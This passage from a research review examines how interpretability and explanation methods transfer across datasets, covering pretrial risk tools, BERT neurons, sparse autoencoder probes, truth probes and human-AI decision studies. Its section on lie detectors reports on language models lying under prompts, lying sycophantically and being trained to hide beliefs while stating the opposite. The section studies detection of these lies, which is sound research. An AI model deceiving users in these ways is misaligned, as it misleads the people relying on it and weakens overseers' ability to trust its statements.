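The PSA ranks people about equally well in both settings, but its individual factors do not all apply equally well. In Bernalillo County, the correlation between the age factor and new criminal activity was −0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Severson and Ferguson suggest rescoring age for the local population. In the other two districts, Severson and colleagues ranked the factors with two machine-learning models, and age came first in both. A 21-year-old defendant would get two points for age in either setting, but those points would reflect a clear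 local pattern only in the two districts.

Some of this contrast may come from the methods, since the two studies included different additional variables when ranking the factors. The gap at score 6 may also exist because defendants in the two districts had more time to be arrested. They spent an average of 114 days at liberty before their cases closed, while the median in Bernalillo County was 50 days.

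The 2025 study also shows why many places could not follow the advice to train locally. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six districts and had to drop about 80% of them, largely because the jail records were unreliable. Some release logs were handwritten or so badly scanned that software couldn't read them. Race or ethnicity was missing for 64.6% of the remaining cases. Four of the six districts lacked records good enough to check an existing tool, let alone train a new one.

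Losses of accuracy are common in this field and are known as predictive shrinkage. Hamilton's *Predictive Shrinkage*, a training page for agencies, cites a 2025 study that found AUC fell when agencies used two widely adopted families of tools outside their original settings. One of these families is the Ohio Risk Assessment System. More than 50 jurisdictions have adopted its pretrial tool, according to a report from Yolo County, California.

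It is less clear how much of the loss local retraining would recover. Advancing Pretrial's *Why It Matters*, a page from the PSA's research programme, announces a study of whether adapting the PSA to single jurisdictions makes it more accurate and less biased. Even training a model on good local data may not show which reasons are right, because several points tables can be about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem for RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalonia, and cautions that its results may not hold in other jurisdictions.

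## Language models: features and probes tested on other datasets

Officials in Florida and Kentucky could say what they counted as a prior arrest, but a language model's neurons come without definitions, so researchers have to work out what each one detects. They usually run a large collection of texts through the model, pick out those that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. The resulting label is supposed to hold for every input, whereas attributions on text score the words of a single input.

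### One neuron read on four datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. They used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of English Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron.

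On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only the Quora data would probably have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

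To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators read sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set, and note any pattern. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were those that most activated a neuron, those that most activated a random direction (a random weighted sum of neurons), or a random sample.

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
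|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most of the patterns were therefore real, but they changed with the dataset. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron represents a concept. The sample is small, however. The paper's counts by dataset total only 25 sets for neurons, so the annotators can have read sets from more than one dataset for at most 12 neurons.

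### Why the meaning changed

This is partly because the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source from its activations. Suppose each sentence had two coordinates and a neuron measured the first. A question about a song at (0.9, 5) and a sentence about the war at (0.9, −5) would activate the neuron equally, although they are far apart and unrelated. If they came from different datasets, someone who looked at one dataset's top-activating sentences would see only one of them.

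Bolukbasi and colleagues think patterns appear at all mostly because neighbouring sentences in this space are similar. If the top sentences for a neuron happen to lie close together, they will share a theme whether or not the neuron measures it. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set. The illusion persisted without the most remote 1% of Quora questions, which had taken 48% of the top places, so a handful of odd sentences did not cause it.

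Some directions keep a meaning across datasets. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, and 1.9% passed in all four datasets, compared with about 0.5% expected if the datasets were unrelated. The words with the most such neurons were ones like "can", "is" and "are", which would be uninformative labels. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

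### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron may be the wrong unit to label, because a model can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to separate them. It turns the model's activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = f(W₁x + b₁)

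x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few entries of z active. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each one stands for a single concept. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B model has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on average. That is too many to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels from the texts that activate each latent most. Human annotators followed the same procedure when they gave neuron 221 three meanings.

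Sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents can't be checked against the concepts a language model uses, because no one has a list of those concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latents help with a practical task. They collected 113 yes/no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained two kinds of probe on the language model's activations at the last token of the text. Ordinary probes used the activations directly, and SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

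For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the probe that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the candidates changed the selection on 14 of the 113 datasets and made the average test result slightly worse. SAE probes did not help on average with scarce training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels either.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, using a single dataset, found a slight advantage for SAE probes. In the larger collection, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues copied the earlier study's method of taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. The original advantage may have come from an unusual dataset, a weak comparison, or both.

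### A latent for living rooms

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions. They changed the language of three datasets and used harder versions of two language tests. In others, they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression usually transferred better than the SAE probe.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The latent detects the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room, which a researcher with only English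 texts could not have discovered.

SAE probes might also transfer badly because they include irrelevant latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their labels were, then kept only the top one. The AUC on the altered data rose by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a question-answering task, far less than it had fallen, so the latents themselves were the main problem.

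Labels can also be wrong on the original data. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent responded to punctuation, and it distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. This latent was useful for revealing the flaw in the dataset, but an ordinary probe revealed it too.

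### Google DeepMind's result and an objection

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for probes that detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on datasets unlike the training data. Probes built from about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar datasets. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also transferred worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The team made SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these results.

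Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such tests provide little evidence about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not transfer better than an ordinary one. He thinks a fairer test would let people use the labels to choose which latents a probe may use. The experiment in which a language model ranked the latents was close to this test and showed only a small gain, but it covered just three tasks. The DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs, because a method that had found the right concepts should at least have come close.

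The negative result may not hold for other kinds of model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features of image models did better than the original activations on out-of-domain images. Computing the latents differently might also help. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that SAEs transfer poorly partly because they fail to recover the underlying variables when a model represents many of them with the same neurons. Sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best few latents separately for each input, did recover them in the paper's tests. Those tests use new combinations of familiar concepts, which is a narrower change than a new language or topic.

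### Truth probes and the word "not"

Ordinary probes also have transfer problems, which researchers have studied most closely in probes for truth. Such a probe is often a logistic regression that uses the model's activations at the end of a statement to estimate how likely the statement is to be true. Its coefficients form a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

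Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for LLaMA 30b. The probe is a small neural network rather than a single direction. They trained it on statements about all topics but one and tested it on the remaining topic, where it was right 69% to 97% of the time. They then tested it on sentences containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

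| Topic left out of training | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated, after retraining with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%, and five of the six results in the middle column are below that. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. For the last column, they added the ordinary statements on the same topic and negated statements on the other topic to the training data, and the results were still poor. But in the test on scientific facts, only about 550 of roughly 16,600 training statements were negated, which may be too few for the probes to learn from.

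*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that the probes may have learned how likely a statement is to appear as text, rather than whether it is true. Because Paris and France are closely associated, "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" are both likely, but only the first is true. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones.

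Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that such associations would no longer help. In the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

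*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements and has no access to the model.

| Training → test | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller → Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Larger → smaller | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the wording gives no help, so the probes must have used something in the model. The second row gives the results without the opposites. A high first number and a low second one make a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false, so the wording classifier gets every answer wrong. The probe on the 13B model makes almost the same mistake, and the one on the 70B model does little better than chance.

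A probe can be accurate on new data even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model became as confident as it is about true statements. On the 13B model, the logistic regression probe trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy but scored only 0.07 on this test, so it was a poor explanation of the model's answers. A simpler probe, which points from the average false statement to the average true one, scored 0.85 when trained on cities and their negations.

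### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with a simple model of the activations a of a statement:

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points towards truth in ordinary statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

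According to this formula, true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P) if they are ordinary and by 2(t_G − t_P) if they are negated. Suppose a probe trained only on ordinary statements points along t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements then depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe transfers if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

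Which vector is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about a third, and t_G dominates by the middle layers. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on simple statements about cities mislabels almost all negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but classifies them well in the middle layers. Its accuracy on statements without negation is nearly perfect from layer 4 on, so testing it only on those would not reveal the problem.

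Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues think the two directions found there reflect a transitional stage. Choosing a later layer can therefore fix the failure without new training data, at least in this model. A later layer isn't always enough, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on the last layers of an older model.

Bürger and colleagues also built a new classifier from t_G and compared it with logistic regression. They trained both on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements.

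| Test data | New classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics, ordinary and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

Logistic regression did just as well as the new method on unseen topics, so balanced training data were enough to fix the failure on negations. The new method helped more with the role-play replies, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem from a buyer. That test used only 49 lies and 55 honest replies, all from one model.

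Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes transferred worse as statements took more steps to check. A clear truth direction appeared in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but in much later layers for arithmetic or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the direction and could improve transfer to factual tasks.

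### Lies that the probes had not seen

Later tests suggest that the 95% for role-play is optimistic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on a dataset of 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. When the prompts differ, a probe can succeed by recognising the character instead of the falsehood. The task also differs from the earlier one because the conspiracy theorist believes what he says, while the estate agent knows about the termites.

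Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. When prompts induced 31 models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. The best detector on these models was a language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did best partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

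Probes transfer better when they are trained on more kinds of data. Poulis and colleagues cite a study in which probes trained on one task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) also cites a benefit from joint training, but still describes transfer between datasets as a challenge.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did not detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another category, which the paper calls expectation-inverted lying, had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the categories did well on all of them. One direction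 can therefore work for every kind of lie in the collection, but this doesn't show that it would detect a kind missing from the training data.

The source of the training examples may matter as much as their variety. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, suggests that detectors trained on lies the model didn't produce itself learn the wrong features. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other traits, which extends the remedy for negations to characters and motives.

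Even a probe with good training data may need replacing when the model changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between sycophantic lies and the five types of truth much better in base models than in the chat models made from them. The later training had moved the direction for sycophantic lies away from the directions for the five types of truth.

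## People using explanations in different decision tasks

Most explanations are for people making decisions, such as judges, loan officers and fraud analysts, but even a faithful explanation may not improve those decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people make with and without them, but usually in only one task.

### Reoffending and forests

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran the same experiment with two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the reoffending task than of the tree task.

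Each participant judged 32 cases. They made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final one. A control group saw no explanation, and the other four groups each saw one kind:

- feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each feature in general
- feature contribution, which is an attribution for the single prediction, like SHAP's
- nearest neighbours, which are similar cases from the data
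- counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to predict something else

Wang and Yin measured whether each kind of explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it appropriately, following it when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of these three aims. In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of them. An extended version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with simple and complex models. Feature contributions kept this advantage when the model was complex.

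Wang and Yin think prior knowledge explains the difference. This is plausible, because most people have some idea whether prior arrests should count against a defendant, but few know what an area's elevation implies about its trees. But with only two tasks, anything else that differs between them could explain the result, including the features and how well people do without help. The forest experiment was also smaller, with about 112 people per group compared with 156 in the other. An effect there would have to be about 18% larger to reach statistical significance, so some of the contrast may come from sample size. A better test would use one task and teach half the participants about it beforehand.

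### Cases unlike the training data

People might be most useful on the kinds of cases missing from a model's training data, where the model is weakest. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using COMPAS and two other datasets. One, ICPSR, records whether US defendants broke the terms of their pretrial release. The other contains short online biographies, and participants had to choose each person's profession from five options.

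Liu and colleagues trained the recidivism models only on older defendants and the biography model only on longer biographies. The out-of-domain cases were defendants under 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and biographies of fewer than 281 characters. For each dataset, 1,296 crowdworkers each judged ten in-domain and ten out-of-domain cases. The table shows how accurate people and models were on their own.

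| Task | People, in-domain | Model, in-domain | People, out-of-domain | Model, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Biographies | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Some participants got no help. Others saw explanations during a short training phase, and some of those participants also saw explanations while deciding. The explanations were either static, with important features in colour, or interactive, letting people change a feature and see how the prediction changed.

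People did worse than the model alone on in-domain cases in all three tasks, whatever help they had. The gap was generally smaller on out-of-domain cases, but no group significantly beat the model. On ICPSR, the gap between unaided people and the model narrowed because the model's accuracy fell by 13 points out-of-domain, while theirs fell by 5.

Help during the decision improved accuracy only on the biographies. This partly fits Wang and Yin's account, since participants in pilot interviews felt more confident about professions and found those explanations easier to understand. But the biography model was 20 points more accurate than unaided people in-domain, so copying its predictions would have helped a lot. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

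Wang and Yin treat predicting reoffending as the more familiar task, while Liu and colleagues describe the same task as outside the average person's experience. Participants tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuitions, which helps only if those intuitions are right. One pilot participant saw that a violent charge counted towards a prediction that someone would keep the terms of release, and thought it should count against it.

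In both recidivism tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 points more often in-domain than out-of-domain. The same drop occurred among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so people's predictions about young defendants must differ from the models'. The drop therefore does not show that explanations helped people notice when the models were unreliable. On the biographies, agreement was slightly higher out-of-domain.

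Participants in the recidivism tasks found help more useful when the explanations were interactive, but the interactivity did not make them more accurate. On COMPAS, participants who used interactive explanations were also more likely to name race and sex among the features that most influenced their decisions.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Most of these participants were crowdworkers with no experience making the decision. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional fraud analysts instead. An online retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score, and analysts review the uncertain cases. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree-based models.

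Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They made five main changes:

- The share of fraud was 15%, the actual rate among reviewed purchases, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
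- The main measure was lost revenue rather than accuracy.
- Two control conditions showed explanations with random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, first study | Seconds per decision, second study |
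|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 45.7 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 43.0 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 50.3 | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | – | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | – | 62.2 |

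In the first study, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. Random and irrelevant explanations did about as well as real ones.

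The conflict over explanations is smaller than it looks. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy in the first study, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. SHAP's lead of 8.7 points is a little under two standard errors.

### Which changes to the fraud study mattered

The new measure is the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would bring in. A missed $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss because fraud attracts more fraud and penalties from card processors. Blocking a genuine $100 purchase counts as only an $80 loss because many customers will pay another way and few will leave for good. As with German Credit, accuracy does not reflect this difference in cost. Approving every purchase in the second study would have been 85% accurate, better than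 the analysts in any condition. If fraudulent and genuine purchases have the same average value, it would also have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than was lost in any condition.

The model's score raised accuracy by nearly 6 points but reduced lost revenue by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, so how much the score appears to help depends on the measure. The choice of measure doesn't explain why the two studies got different results for explanations, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second study either.

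The share of fraud explains more of the difference between the studies' results. Applying the first study's error rates to a sample with 15% fraud gives an accuracy of 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The first study's finding that analysts were most accurate with data alone therefore depended on its artificial sample. But accuracy would still have been 6 to 8 points higher with explanations than with the score, so the share of fraud can't explain why that advantage disappeared.

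The analysts' behaviour must have changed as well. With the score alone, they caught 25% of the fraud in the first study and 49% in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may perform worse on a sample where half the purchases are fraudulent. The analysts also had more practice by the second study, and the first study tested the score alone on only 200 transactions. Since all the changes came at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

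The option to escalate purchases mainly affected decision times. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated purchase, and the score cut escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%. This drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per decision. Escalations account for less of the time that explanations added, because analysts escalated at close to the same rate with explanations as with the score alone.

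The control conditions show why asking users for their opinion is not enough. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score and 36% with LIME, but they decided no better with LIME. They also rated the random and irrelevant explanations lower but performed no worse with them. An article on AIhub, a site for AI research news, describes a similar result when people matched conference papers to reviewers: explanations made them more confident but no better at the task.

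These analysts knew their task far better than Wang and Yin's participants knew theirs, so prior knowledge is not enough to make feature attributions useful, though it may still be necessary. The results come from only three analysts, though no others were available for this work.

### Model accuracy, participants and pay

An explanation may appear to help in one task but not in another only because the model is better in the first. Suppose an explanation persuades people to follow the model in 70% of cases instead of 50%, without helping them tell its good predictions from its bad ones. On Liu and colleagues' in-domain biographies, where the model is 84.1% accurate and people are 63.5% accurate, average accuracy would rise from 73.8% to 77.9%. On the out-of-domain ICPSR defendants, it would fall from 55.5% to 55.3%. Measuring only accuracy would therefore suggest that the explanation helps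 only with biographies, even though it affects people the same way in both tasks.

Real experiments fit this pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the model alone outperformed both unaided people and the best human-AI team. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that the model's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy, and found no conclusive evidence that explanations mattered. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested a game and a simulated radiology task. It found that explanations did not reduce excessive reliance on automated advice and sometimes increased it. Explanations also shortened completion times, unlike in the second fraud study.

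Participants and incentives differ between studies too. Liu and colleagues paid crowdworkers an average of $11.31 an hour and set no time limit, while fraud analysts know that their employer cares about speed. Some of the analysts seem to have checked the explanations against the data more carefully during the experiment than they would at work, which may have exaggerated the delay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) is about designing incentives for such studies.

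Researchers often ask participants to guess what a model will predict rather than make the decision themselves. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that results from such substitute tasks did not predict results from actual decisions. *Transferable XAI* (2026) tested explanations designed to help people carry their understanding of a model from one domain to another. Participants given these explanations recalled the relevant factors better than those given ordinary ones. However, participants mainly estimated the AI's output, so the study doesn't show that the explanations would help them make better decisions in the new domain.

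Some differences between tasks are probably real. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people outperform the model unless they let people verify its answer. A highlighted phrase such as "performs heart surgery" largely confirms that a biography belongs to a surgeon, but no highlighted feature can confirm that a defendant will reoffend. This explains Liu and colleagues' results about as well as prior knowledge does. It fits Wang and Yin's results less well, because feature contributions helped in their reoffending task, although they measured understanding and trust rather than whether people outperformed the model.

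*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) tries to measure such differences by estimating how much people could gain if they fully used the information available to them. It re-analyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging a text's sentiment. Compared with what people achieved with the AI's prediction alone, full use of the text could raise accuracy by roughly 10% in the deception task and 15% in the sentiment task. The tasks differed substantially in how much explanations added to what people could already do, and in the deception task all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. An explanation can therefore fail in a new task because people ignore it or because it adds little, and only the first problem calls for a better presentation.

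### Large comparisons and the role of feedback

The largest recent comparison is more favourable to explanations, but it can't isolate their effect. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

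The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each of these factors separately and call the results exploratory. They also found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from crowdworkers may understate the benefit for others. Their collection excludes simple predictive models like those in the recidivism experiments, so it provides little evidence about attributions such as SHAP. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a smaller meta-analysis of classification tasks, found that people did better with explainable AI, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

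The results may also be mixed because participants rarely learn whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, comparing human-AI teams with the better of the human and the AI alone. In experiments with explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the teams did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

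Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when to rely on the AI, and that explanations give them something to learn from. If so, an explanation that fails in a half-hour experiment might still help someone who uses it every day. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 of the 370 results, and none of the 74 studies compared groups with and without feedback. Fraud analysts would be good participants for such a comparison, because they get regular feedback at work but got none during Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment.

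## What a multi-domain evaluation requires

For OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues explained up to 1,000 predictions per dataset, which is enough to measure a method's average score on each dataset fairly precisely. But they used only seven real datasets, a much smaller sample for judging whether one method will also beat another on new datasets.

### Counting datasets instead of rows

On OpenXAI's neural networks, the gradient has a better prediction gap (PGI) than SHAP on six of the seven real datasets. The sign test estimates how easily that could happen by chance. If neither method were better in general, each dataset would be a coin toss, and seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. In seven of these the gradient wins six times, and in one it wins all seven. Equally lopsided results in SHAP's favour would be just as surprising, so the probability doubles:

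p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 128 = 0.125

This misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Seven wins out of seven would give p = 2 × 1/128 = 0.016. With five datasets, even five wins would give p = 0.0625, which is still above the threshold.

The sign test ignores the size of each win, but the result is still inconclusive when size is taken into account. The gradient's lead over SHAP ranges from −0.007 on German Credit to 0.162 on Adult. The average lead is 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.056, so the standard error is 0.056/√7 = 0.021, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.09. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from differences between datasets. If the other datasets resemble German Credit, where each method's average has a standard error of 0.004, the choice of rows accounts for about 1% of the variance, so explaining even a million rows per dataset would hardly narrow the interval.

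Suppose a method is better on 80% of datasets of some kind. With seven such datasets, a two-sided sign test reaches p < 0.05 only if the method wins on all seven, which would happen just 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With 20 datasets, 15 wins are enough, and the method would get at least that many about 80% of the time. Comparing many methods requires a stricter threshold for each comparison. Six methods form 15 pairs, and dividing 0.05 by 15 gives a threshold of 0.0033. With ten datasets, a method would have to win on all ten to meet it.

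### Eight evaluations from seven sources

These calculations assume that the datasets are independent, and a recent fairness study illustrates how easily the count can be inflated. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran one fairness method on eight evaluations, in areas from criminal justice to farm lending. The method gives each group its own cut-off so that the groups receive positive predictions at similar rates. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates before and after, using two or three models per evaluation. The method narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05. Narla concludes that the method's effect depends on the size of the initial gap.

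Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records because another version failed to download. Narla acknowledges this and revises the count from 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. But models trained on the same data aren't independent either. The 14 cases with large gaps come from only four sources (COMPAS, a US census survey, the law school records and a set of school grades), and the four cases with small gaps come from two. A gap near zero also has little room to narrow, so even a method that changed the gaps at random would produce part of the pattern.

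The five cases in which a large gap widened depended on how Narla measured the gap. The COMPAS test set contained one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and groups that small can determine the whole gap. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap widened from 0.545 to 0.714 with every group included, but narrowed from 0.385 to 0.187 without groups of fewer than 30 people. Excluding these small groups reversed four of the five cases. The fifth reversed when the cut-offs were chosen on data the model had not been trained on. An average over all the evaluations would have hidden these problems. The corrected pattern still needs testing on new datasets, since both checks used the original ones.

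### Choosing datasets by their properties

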